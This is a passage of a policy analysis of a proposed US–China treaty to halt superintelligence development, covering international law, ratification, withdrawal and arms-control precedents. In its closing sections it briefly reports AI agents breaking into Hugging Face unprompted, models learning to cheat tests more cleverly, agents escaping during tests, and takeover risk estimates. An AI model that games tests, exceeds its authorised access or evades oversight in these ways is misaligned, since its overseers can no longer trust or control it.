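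A ruling against the treaty's members might have little practical effect. The WTO's appeal body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. The United States has since appealed the steel rulings to that body, which leaves them without legal force. Other governments could still retaliate with their own restrictions. China would also have to defend a policy similar to the American chip controls it challenged at the WTO in December 2022.

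### Using force against outsiders

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The two exceptions are self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", under Article 51, and force authorised by the Security Council. Article 103 gives duties under the Charter priority over duties under any other agreement, and the Vienna Convention's rules on successive treaties are expressly subject to it. The United States and China therefore could not create a right to bomb a third country by signing a treaty with each other.

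Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, and argue that the speed of an ASI could make it necessary to act first. Many governments accept that a country may defend itself before an attack hits it. But the traditional test, from a dispute over a British raid on an American steamer in 1837, requires a threat so immediate that it leaves no time to deliberate. The threat from a laboratory that might build ASI in two years would not meet that test.

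Past practice also counts against them. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it said it was defending itself against a future bomb. The Security Council, including the United States and China, unanimously condemned the attack. The draft also lists the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 among its precedents, but China condemned those strikes as a violation of the Charter.

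The traditional test for self-defence assumes that a country can survive the first attack. If a finished ASI could kill everyone before anyone responded, a right to self-defence that began only with the attack would be worthless. This is a serious argument, and governments might accept it if they came to share this fear. It would also be easy to abuse, because a government could bomb a rival's data centre and cite secret evidence about what the rival was training there.

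The legal position would be somewhat better between members, since each would have agreed to the measures beforehand. But lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to an attack on its territory, and a state could probably withdraw that consent once an attack was imminent. A country that never joined would not have consented to the measures.

The clause on force could endanger the rest of the treaty. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not agree to set it aside. The International Law Commission lists the ban on aggression among these norms. Article 44 does not allow the parties to save the remaining articles, so the limits on training would be void along with the clause on force. A court would probably try to read the clause as permitting only what the UN Charter permits, and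 drafters could remove the doubt by writing that limit into the clause.

Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state joined because of an unlawful threat of force. If the United States and China threatened to destroy a country's data centres unless it signed, its signature would have no legal effect. Economic pressure does not void a treaty, so refusing to sell chips is a legally safer way to persuade a country to join.

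Sabotage would raise similar problems. A cyberattack that destroyed hardware would probably count as force. A milder attack might not, but it could still violate the target country's sovereignty. States may sometimes break their own obligations to make another state honour its obligations to them. That would not justify sabotaging a country outside the treaty, because that country would not have promised to refrain from building ASI.

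### What the Security Council could add

The Security Council could remove most of these difficulties. If it decided that developing ASI threatened peace, it could order every UN member to stop selling chips to a country, or authorise force against it. The Council has imposed general duties before, in Resolution 1540 (2004), which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on ASI could bind France and India without their joining the treaty. Article 103 of the UN Charter would give it priority over trade agreements, and GATT Article XXI has a separate exception for actions that fulfil Charter duties to keep the peace.

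| Measure against a country outside the treaty | Without a Security Council decision | With one that covers the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Visa bans, or an end to voluntary aid | Generally lawful | Lawful, and possibly compulsory for all UN members |
| Refusing to sell AI chips | Arguable under the security exception | Lawful |
| Refusing to sell ordinary chips | Hard to justify | Lawful |
| Destroying hardware by cyberattack or air strike | Unlawful, except in genuine self-defence | Lawful |

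A resolution needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. If the United States and China agreed, they would still need Russia, France and Britain to vote for it or abstain. Those three might be more willing to support the companion draft than the MIRI draft, because only the companion draft guarantees them seats on its own council.

The veto also prevents the Security Council from ever acting against either founder. A court would also be unlikely to help. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, and China does not accept its Article 66, which lets a state take some disputes about a treaty's validity to the International Court of Justice.

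### How the United States would join

Two-thirds of the senators present must consent to what the US Constitution calls a treaty, so 34 could defeat one if all 100 voted. The Senate can also delay a treaty by not acting on it. President Richard Nixon asked it to approve the Vienna Convention in a letter included in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), and 55 years later it still has not.

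A president can avoid the need for two-thirds of the Senate by making an executive agreement, either alone or with ordinary majorities in both chambers of Congress. For China the difference would be small at first, because treaties and executive agreements both bind the United States under international law. But an agreement that rests on one president's authority is easier for the next to abandon. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote in 2016. Donald Trump withdrew from it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again.

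US law may also prevent a president from making such an agreement alone. An arms control statute requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for commitments that limit the country's armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way. The statute might well cover the MIRI draft, which would cap training in military data centres. Even if it didn't, Congress would probably have to pass laws to punish companies that broke the cap and to pay for inspections.

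The limits on research would also have to comply with the US Constitution, because a treaty cannot override its protection of free speech. If an American court struck down the ban on publishing some research, the government could not enforce it. The United States would then be in breach even if its president wanted to comply, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties says that domestic law does not excuse breaking a treaty. Negotiators could reduce this risk by letting each country enforce the limits only as far as its constitution allows, though China might see that as a loophole.

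### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. A treaty will almost certainly still need votes from both parties to reach two-thirds of the Senate. The larger change is that Trump will also need Democratic votes to pass an agreement by ordinary majorities, and to pass the laws and funding to carry it out. Democratic leaders will decide whether and when the Senate votes.

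The elections could help or hurt the chances of a treaty. Sanders, who has called for one, usually votes with the Democrats, but many members of both parties favour tough policies towards China. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected relations to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress convened. Trump can still agree to modest guardrails by himself if they need no new law, so the elections may push him towards weaker commitments.

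### How China would join

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The committee has about 170 members, meets every couple of months, and rarely opposes the leadership. China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement less than four months after the signing ceremony.

China can also delay ratification when it has a reason to. China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has not ratified it either. If a treaty on ASI stalled in the Senate, the Standing Committee might wait too.

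Between signing and entry into force, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention would bar each country from defeating the treaty's purpose, unless it made clear that it would not join. Rushing to train the largest possible models before the cap took effect would arguably break that rule. Because this period could last for years, the two governments could agree to apply the cap provisionally from the day they signed, which Article 25 permits.

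### Leaving the treaty

A treaty with no exit clause is hard to leave lawfully, because Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Major powers seldom accept such terms in treaties that limit their own weapons. The MIRI draft follows the usual practice and allows withdrawal with 12 months' notice.

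The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how quickly a withdrawal clause can end an agreement. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice. The US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. In February 2019 the Trump administration accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and gave notice without asking the Senate. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Scher and colleagues note that in 2025 Russia announced it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits.

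Approval by two-thirds of the Senate does not stop a later president from leaving a treaty. The Constitution contains no rule on withdrawal, and the Supreme Court declined to decide the question in 1979, after Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress could try to restrict withdrawal by law, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. No court has tested that law. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally decides on both ratification and withdrawal, but the Communist Party's leaders would make the decision in practice.

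The INF case also shows a weakness in the draft's exit terms. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, as soon as it gave notice, arguing that Russia had already broken the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows suspension after a serious breach. Under a treaty on ASI, either country could accuse the other of hiding a data centre, suspend its own obligations and resume large training runs at once, without first surrendering its chips during the 12-month notice period.

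A treaty's own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, so negotiators could require both countries to keep the cap and the inspections in place during a dispute. They would also need a third party to settle the dispute, because the draft's consensus rule would let the accused country block a decision indefinitely.

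## Have two-power agreements led to wider ones before?

Wider treaties have followed agreements between two great powers several times, but in most of those cases many countries were already negotiating, and the two powers' agreement broke a deadlock. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. The closest precedents are in Cold War arms control and climate diplomacy.

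### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

Messages between Washington and Moscow travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) describes how Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev broadcast a reply to President John F. Kennedy on the radio rather than wait for diplomats to deliver it. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for emergencies. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

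The hotline agreement came before the test ban treaty, but the dates don't fit well with the idea that one led to the other. Test ban negotiations had begun in Geneva in 1958, and Kennedy's *American University Commencement* speech announced a new round in Moscow ten days before the hotline agreement. The line did not start working until 30 August 1963, after the three governments had signed the treaty. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, did call the line a "first step" and hoped that broader measures would follow.

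The idea of a direct line also predated the crisis. Both governments had proposed better communications in 1962 as part of much larger disarmament plans, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union would not separate that proposal from the rest of its plan. In December, after the crisis, the United States suggested adopting such measures one at a time, and six months later the two countries had a hotline agreement.

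Negotiators rescued the test ban in a similar way, by leaving out underground tests, which removed the long dispute over inspections. They then finished in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) credit Kennedy's speech and secret messages between the leaders with improving the atmosphere. The hotline agreement may have helped a little, but it seems more likely that the crisis pushed both agreements forward.

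Other countries had almost no say in the treaty's text. Britain had its own bomb and had taken part in the talks from the start, but even it had to ask to be included when Prime Minister Harold Macmillan learned of private US–Soviet meetings in January 1963, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. Still, 116 countries eventually signed, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a summary on the website Atomic Archive. Most of them had no tests to give up. France and China, which would have had to give up tests, did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

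China had good reason to see the treaty as aimed at it. Burr and Montford show that Kennedy's advisers wanted to isolate Beijing and considered joint US–Soviet military action against its nuclear programme. Kennedy told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to sound out Khrushchev, but Khrushchev did not respond to the hints. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Under the MIRI draft, China would instead be a party to a treaty that allows force against outsiders.

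The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed only in 1996 and has still not taken effect.

The hotline never grew into a wider agreement, but other governments set up separate lines between two countries. France and Britain each opened one to Moscow in the 1960s, and China opened lines to Russia and the United States in 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. American and Soviet leaders used theirs during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, although by then they had faster ways to communicate. Simon and Simon think its main value was symbolic, because a leader who used it was asking the other to treat the message as sincere.

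If they are right, the US–China incident channel could be useful even if it never led to a treaty. But they expect this effect only when leaders talk privately and both see the situation as a crisis, so they would not expect it from a channel that mostly carried technical warnings between engineers.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva, which they chaired together. Ireland had promoted the idea of such a treaty at the UN since 1959. The main obstacle had been an American plan for a nuclear force shared with European allies, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions. The two countries could draft the treaty together only after the United States gave up that plan, according to the National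 Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents.

The joint draft had two large gaps. The article on inspections was blank, because the two powers could not agree on it, and no separate article dealt with their own disarmament. Other countries obtained several changes before the first signings on 1 July 1968:

- Mexico proposed an article on disarmament, which became a duty to negotiate "in good faith".
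- Italy and West Germany objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and Washington accepted a term of 25 years, after which the parties would vote on whether to extend it.
- Members of Euratom, the European nuclear agency, won the right to arrange inspections as a group.
- Mexico and others pressed for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

None of this changed the basic division between five countries that could keep nuclear weapons and all the others, which could not acquire them. The disarmament article set no deadline. Still, the signed treaty was noticeably better for non-nuclear states than the two powers' first draft.

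The negotiators also didn't have to design an inspection agency, because the IAEA had existed since 1957, but they still argued about inspections. Moscow suspected that Euratom's members, all American allies, wanted to inspect themselves. It accepted the American wording in January 1968. The treaty text published by the IAEA allows countries to make their inspection agreements with the agency "individually or together with other States". A treaty on ASI would have no comparable agency to use.

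The General Assembly endorsed the NPT on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Israel and Pakistan voted in favour and India abstained, but none of the three ever joined. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, said that with China on one side and Pakistan on the other she had to keep the option of building a bomb. Canada's envoy warned her that refusing to join could lead his country's parliament to review its aid to India and nuclear cooperation with it, but she did not change her mind.

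One refusal also led to others. Pakistan would not sign unless India did, and Argentina and Chile held out along with Brazil. France and China, both already nuclear powers, did not join until 1992.

The NPT's history is only partly encouraging for Scher and colleagues. The two superpowers promoted the treaty together and could offer aid and alliances, and most of the world joined. But some of the countries that mattered most were the hardest to persuade, because they had the strongest reasons to want nuclear weapons.

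In the mid-1960s, American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. Five more countries have built them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa (which later gave them up) and North Korea. That is a good outcome by the usual standards of arms control, but a treaty on ASI would have to do better. Scholars disagree about how much credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves. Etel Solingen, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that leaders' need to survive politically at home may have mattered more.

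### Chemical weapons

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement on chemical weapons on 1 June 1990. Both countries agreed to stop making them, allow inspections by the other side, and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. At the time the United States had roughly 30,000 tonnes and the Soviet Union roughly 40,000. The agreement never entered into force. The two sides did not settle the details of inspection and destruction, and a global treaty superseded it.

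Negotiators in Geneva had been working on that global treaty for about a decade before Bush and Gorbachev signed. The bilateral agreement still helped them, because it showed that the two largest owners would give up most of their stocks. From 1989 the two countries had also exchanged data and arranged visits to each other's sites, which gave their officials some practice.

Other countries then forced a change to the 1990 plan, which would have let each power keep 500 tonnes of chemical agent until a conference, eight years into the global treaty, decided that enough countries had joined. Many governments objected that this would divide the world into owners and non-owners, as the NPT had. Bush dropped the condition in May 1991, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to destroy all its chemical weapons.

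In January 1993, 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention within three days. It took effect in 1997 and now has 193 parties, though Egypt and North Korea have never joined and Israel has not ratified it. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons again afterwards.

The chemical weapons agreement is the best precedent for a two-power deal growing into a real ban, but the circumstances were favourable. Chemical weapons had limited value against an army with masks and protective suits, so the two powers could do without them. People could also see the danger without relying on theory, because Iraq had killed thousands with gas at Halabja in 1988.

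### The climate announcement of 2014

On 12 November 2014 in Beijing, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced non-binding climate targets for their countries. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030.

UN negotiations on a new climate agreement had started in 2011 and were due to finish in Paris in December 2015. The hardest dispute to settle was over which countries had to act. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set targets only for richer countries, and American senators had long refused to accept limits that did not also apply to China. The joint announcement weakened that objection. Negotiators also later put a formula from the announcement into the Paris Agreement, under which countries' responsibilities depend partly on "different national circumstances".

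Other governments added a good deal to the Paris Agreement. Small island states and their allies secured the aim of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C, and each country must submit a new climate plan every five years. The agreement took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, partly because the United States and China had formally joined it together that September.

The Paris Agreement could gain so many members because so little in it is binding. Each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement has survived two US withdrawals under Donald Trump because a country that cuts its emissions still gets cleaner air and cheaper solar power when another country leaves. A training cap would be far more fragile. If the United States left and began a very large training run, China would have little reason to keep obeying the cap.

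### Strategic arms, where the limits stayed bilateral

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. Several more treaties followed, and the last, New START, expired in February 2026. In more than fifty years, no other nuclear power accepted limits under these treaties. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined one of them in 1992, but only because the Soviet Union had collapsed and left missiles on their territory.

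The United States and Russia owned about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, so they could make large cuts without worrying much about anyone else. New START allowed each of them 1,550 deployed warheads when China had perhaps 250 in total. An equal limit would have barely restrained China, and a lower one would have kept its arsenal permanently smaller than theirs. When the first Trump administration pressed China to join arms control talks in 2020, the Chinese diplomat Fu Cong said China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level.

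A bilateral arrangement could last that long because no third country was likely to catch up quickly. By contrast, Scher and colleagues estimate that the next AI developer would probably reach the American and Chinese level in a couple of years. A treaty on ASI that stayed bilateral would therefore soon fail.

| Case | What the two powers settled | What others changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
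| Hotline, 1963 | An emergency line | Nothing | Stayed bilateral, but others copied it in pairs |
| Test ban, 1963 | No tests except underground, with Britain | Very little | 116 signatories, without France and China |
| NPT, 1967–68 | No new nuclear powers | Disarmament article, time limit, inspection terms | Nearly universal, without India, Israel and Pakistan |
| Chemical weapons, 1990–93 | Deep cuts to stocks | No remaining stocks for the two powers | Nearly universal ban |
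| Climate, 2014–15 | National targets | The 1.5°C aim and five-year plans | Nearly universal, but the US left twice |
| Strategic arms, 1972–2026 | Limits on missiles and warheads | Nothing | Stayed bilateral and expired |

### What the successful cases have in common

The NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement all came out of multilateral negotiations with their own forums. In each case, two powers removed an obstacle that the other countries could not. No such negotiation exists on capping AI, so a US–China treaty would have to create one. The US–Soviet hotline and strategic arms limits were meant for only two countries, and neither led to a worldwide agreement.

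The two powers also tended to protect what they valued most. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union kept underground testing, and the American military supported the treaty on conditions that included further tests. In 1968 they kept their arsenals. In 2014 the United States and China chose their own emissions targets. Only the strategic arms treaties limited the two powers' most important weapons, and the only other countries to join those were three former Soviet republics. A treaty on ASI would require the United States and China to stop competing in the technology that each most wants to lead, and to bring in the rest of the world soon afterwards, but none of these earlier agreements combined a, comparable concession with wide membership.

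Countries without nuclear weapons were more willing to join a treaty when they got something in return. The NPT offered them peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament, and the Chemical Weapons Convention offered equal treatment. The MIRI draft offers access to chips, but it gives ordinary members less of a voice than either of those treaties.

### Where AI is different

Governments carried out every nuclear test and owned every bomb, so they could stop once they had agreed to. Most frontier AI models, however, are built by private companies. The nearest precedent for a treaty covering private industry is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened commercial plants to inspectors. Chemical companies helped work out how inspections could protect their trade secrets. But the convention let those companies keep nearly all their products, while the MIRI draft would stop AI developers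 from building the next versions of their models.

The technology also changes faster than treaties do. The NPT took about 20 months from the first signatures to entry into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, after four years a model trained at the cap could match one that would take about 80 times as much computation to train today. Applying the cap provisionally from the day of signature would help only if the limits on research applied too. Fast amendments would also help, and the MIRI draft allows them by leaving amendments to the United States and China. An amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all the parties and binds only those that ratify it, and the parties have never amended the treaty.

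AI's commercial value makes an agreement harder to reach. A country can run nuclear reactors without building a bomb, so the NPT could promise access to nuclear power while forbidding weapons. With AI, the general ability that worries Scher and colleagues is also what customers pay for. Fossil fuels pose a similar problem for climate policy, where governments settled for voluntary targets.

AI has also produced no shared fright comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. The danger of nuclear testing was visible well before 1963. An American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and by 1959 American wheat and milk contained radioactive material. AI agents have broken into companies' systems, but governments still disagree about whether such incidents point towards a catastrophe. A worse accident might change that, though Scher and colleagues think a demonstration with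 an actual ASI would come too late to be useful.

Finally, nobody has built ASI, though governments have occasionally banned things in advance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, where no country had put any. A 1977 convention, based on identical American and Soviet drafts, forbids the use of earthquakes, storms and other environmental changes as weapons. These bans were easy to accept because neither power had much invested in what it gave up. By contrast, companies and governments are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

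### A short and selective list

A handful of cases cannot establish a rule, especially when people choose which ones to cite. Scher and colleagues drew mainly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, two of the most widely accepted arms treaties. Someone arguing the opposite could cite the strategic arms treaties.

Failures are also easier to forget. In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed the main elements of a treaty against radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They took the proposal to the disarmament committee in Geneva, much as they had done with the NPT twelve years earlier. This treaty, too, would have banned a weapon that neither country had deployed. The committee discussed it for years but never produced a treaty.

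## Should a treaty start with two countries or with many?

People who want a treaty on superintelligence disagree about who should sign first. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, while other campaigners want a worldwide negotiation from the beginning. Dario Amodei wants democracies to protect their lead over China so that they can slow down. Trump and leading Republicans in Congress think slowing down is the danger.

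### The United States and China first

Scher and colleagues want a treaty with many countries, led by the United States and China because few governments could ignore them both. They expect other countries to join as they come to understand the risk. The coalition would offer reluctant countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions if those incentives failed.

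Two governments can also agree faster than many. Suppose each government had a 90% chance of accepting a given text and decided independently. Two would both accept it 81% of the time, but twenty would all accept it only 12% of the time. Real governments influence one another, and a conference can vote instead of requiring unanimity, but a state that loses the vote can still refuse to sign.

Speed matters more if ASI is close. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI institute, said in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He stressed that any number for this risk is a subjective opinion. But if he is roughly right, a negotiation as slow as the one on autonomous weapons would finish too late.

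Talks between two leaders also suit Trump. *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), a RealClearWire opinion article, appealed to his taste for direct bilateral negotiation and urged him to prevent a race to superintelligence with China. Common Dreams reported that Sanders made almost the same pitch 14 months later and used the same phrase, "the deal of the century".

Scher and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. If only the two countries stopped, another developer would catch up, likely within a couple of years. They reply that a "very ASI-concerned" coalition led by both powers could bring such developers in or suppress their work. This reply depends on how concerned the two governments are about superintelligence. If they had signed mainly to restrain each other, they might not want to sanction France or the United Arab Emirates over a data centre, and a halfheartedly enforced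 halt would favour whoever stayed out.

### Many countries from the beginning

A superintelligence that escaped control in California or Hangzhou would endanger people in Nairobi as much as its makers. Supporters of a wide negotiation conclude that Kenya should have a say in the rules. Countries without frontier developers also have interests that the US and China might trade away, such as access to chips. These countries may be more willing to enforce rules they helped write, and a text negotiated at the UN would be harder to dismiss as a US–China deal to keep everyone else behind.

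The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the best-known appeal of this kind. Maria Ressa, who later became a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced it at the General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for, and to enforce the agreement strongly. The organisers suggested examples, such as AI that copies itself without permission or controls nuclear weapons, but left the final list to governments. With about a month left before that deadline, governments have not announced negotiations on such an agreement.

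Red lines of this sort would restrict abilities and uses, so they might not limit the size of a training run. A separate statement in autumn 2025 went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Andrea Miotti wrote in the online magazine Persuasion that its supporters included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Miotti also said that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers want binding limits on the most powerful AI.

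Some of his colleagues think that middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, should organise without waiting for those two. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and others, proposes a coalition that would grow until it could deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building ASI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a broader case for middle powers to act together in a speech at Davos in January 2026. He wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). His aim was independence, and he did not propose a ban on ASI.

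The Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have some leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and Japan makes other essential chipmaking machines. If all three refused to supply a country that was racing towards ASI, it would struggle to expand its data centres.

A treaty with 150 members but without the United States and China would cover very little frontier training. A supply boycott would work slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep running, and the US could retaliate against allies that depend on it for defence. Taiwan could hardly risk boycotting its main protector. Supporters can reply that a middle-power coalition could be useful without coercing either country. It could agree on a text and on what its members want in return for joining, so that the US and China would have something to sign if they changed their minds after an accident. This seems more realistic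 than coercion, though supporters would have to give up the claim that middle powers could stop ASI by themselves.

### Democracies first

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. According to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, he also wanted the United States and its partners to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", because they would need "breathing room" to slow down.

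A developer that is two years ahead can spend a year testing a system and still be ahead when it resumes development, but one with a one-month lead cannot. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety and that a tight race would bring the greatest risks.

Two days after Amodei published his essay, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation, and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as quoted by Common Dreams. He called for all sides to work together on AI that is open and benefits everyone. The week before, China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony" and trying to monopolise computing power. Neither ministry addressed Amodei's claim that a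 larger lead makes it safer to slow down. They objected to what they took to be his motive, and his company competes with Chinese developers, which makes that suspicion harder to dispel.

A country that slows down alone also uses up its lead. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, a 12-month lead would disappear in 24 months. If the American companies stopped completely, it would disappear in 12. Even the longest lead that Trump mentioned, two years, is well short of the five-year halt that Scher and colleagues think might lower the risk substantially.

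Amodei's supporters could plausibly answer that the lead only has to last until the two countries can verify a deal, and that China would have more reason to accept one if it were far behind. But the United States would protect its lead mainly with chip controls, which Beijing already cites as proof of bad faith. Washington also hasn't said what it would give up the lead for, and the strategy would look more like a route to a treaty if it said so in advance.

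### No treaty

In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and said that only China was happy about it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed new rules into law. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. CBS News reported all three remarks. Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI* reports that Trump also refused to combine American and Chinese work on AI, saying that a leader does not open its doors to a rival.

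This argument is strongest against the United States slowing down alone. Johnson was discussing American legislation, whereas a treaty would also restrict China. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts the argument even for a unilateral slowdown. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he argued that safety rules would affect the race so little that nobody could be sure which side they would help. His reply does not cover a joint halt, which would deliberately end the American lead. A defender of the halt has to argue that the lead is worth giving up because winning the race would be fatal.

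Trump has since left some room for agreement. After the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but that he would oppose any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Timothy Frudd, The Epoch Times, 2026). He would almost certainly oppose a cap on training for that reason. Congress is also divided. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause on advanced development and a ban on ASI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*.

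Other opponents of a grand treaty accept the danger but doubt that a treaty is the way to reduce it. Chang Jun Yan called a deal "next to impossible". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown "might not be the right frame" for Chinese companies and officials. She preferred sharing advice on cybersecurity, keeping AI away from terrorists, and holding technical talks between lower-level officials. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own sake, whatever the other does.

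Sheehan's plan needs no trust or inspectors, so governments could start at once. It should work for precautions that require little sacrifice, such as stopping agents from escaping during tests. It would not help much if the necessary precaution were to stop training, because each country would fear that the other would continue.

### Is the danger overstated?

A treaty would also be a mistake if ASI were far away or harmless. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended the sale of H200 chips to China partly by arguing that AI progress had plateaued. That claim is now out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was unusually good at cyberattacks, and by July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without being told to.

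Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks people who expect AI to take over the world are projecting human behaviour onto machines. His argument does not depend on how fast AI progresses. Alexandr Wang, Meta's current AI chief, disagrees. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

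In his lectures, Christiano argues that training produces models that aim for high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. In Wiblin's summary, the Hugging Face break-in followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not aiming to take full control. LeCun doubts that AI would develop these two traits, and his position would be much harder to hold if agents showed them in future incidents. Christiano's estimate would look too high if much more capable agents kept cheating at tests without showing them.

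### How long would other developers need?

In 2025, Scher and colleagues compared the performance of existing models and estimated that another developer would need a couple of years to reach the American and Chinese level. They admit that nobody knows how long the step from there to ASI would take. A halt by the two countries alone might delay ASI by five years if that step took a further three years, but by little more than two if it took three months.

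Engineers whose projects had become illegal in California could shorten the wait by moving to Paris or Abu Dhabi and taking their knowledge with them. Other developers could shorten it by starting from Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. China might close off that option for its own reasons, since its regulators were considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, according to a July 2026 Reuters report cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Weights that people have already downloaded would remain available.

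A shortage of chips would lengthen the wait. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chip industry, The Straits Times reported. Most other countries would start much further behind, so if the United States and China both refused to sell them chips, the delay could be longer than the 2025 estimate implies. Those countries could still use the chips they already had.

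Trump suggested after Shenzhen that no third country was close, but gave no figures. A model trained from scratch in France or South Korea that matched the best American models would be strong evidence against starting with only two countries. If the gap between the two leaders and everyone else grew to five years, Washington and Beijing would have time to make their own deal work before recruiting others.

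### Does Beijing believe in the danger?

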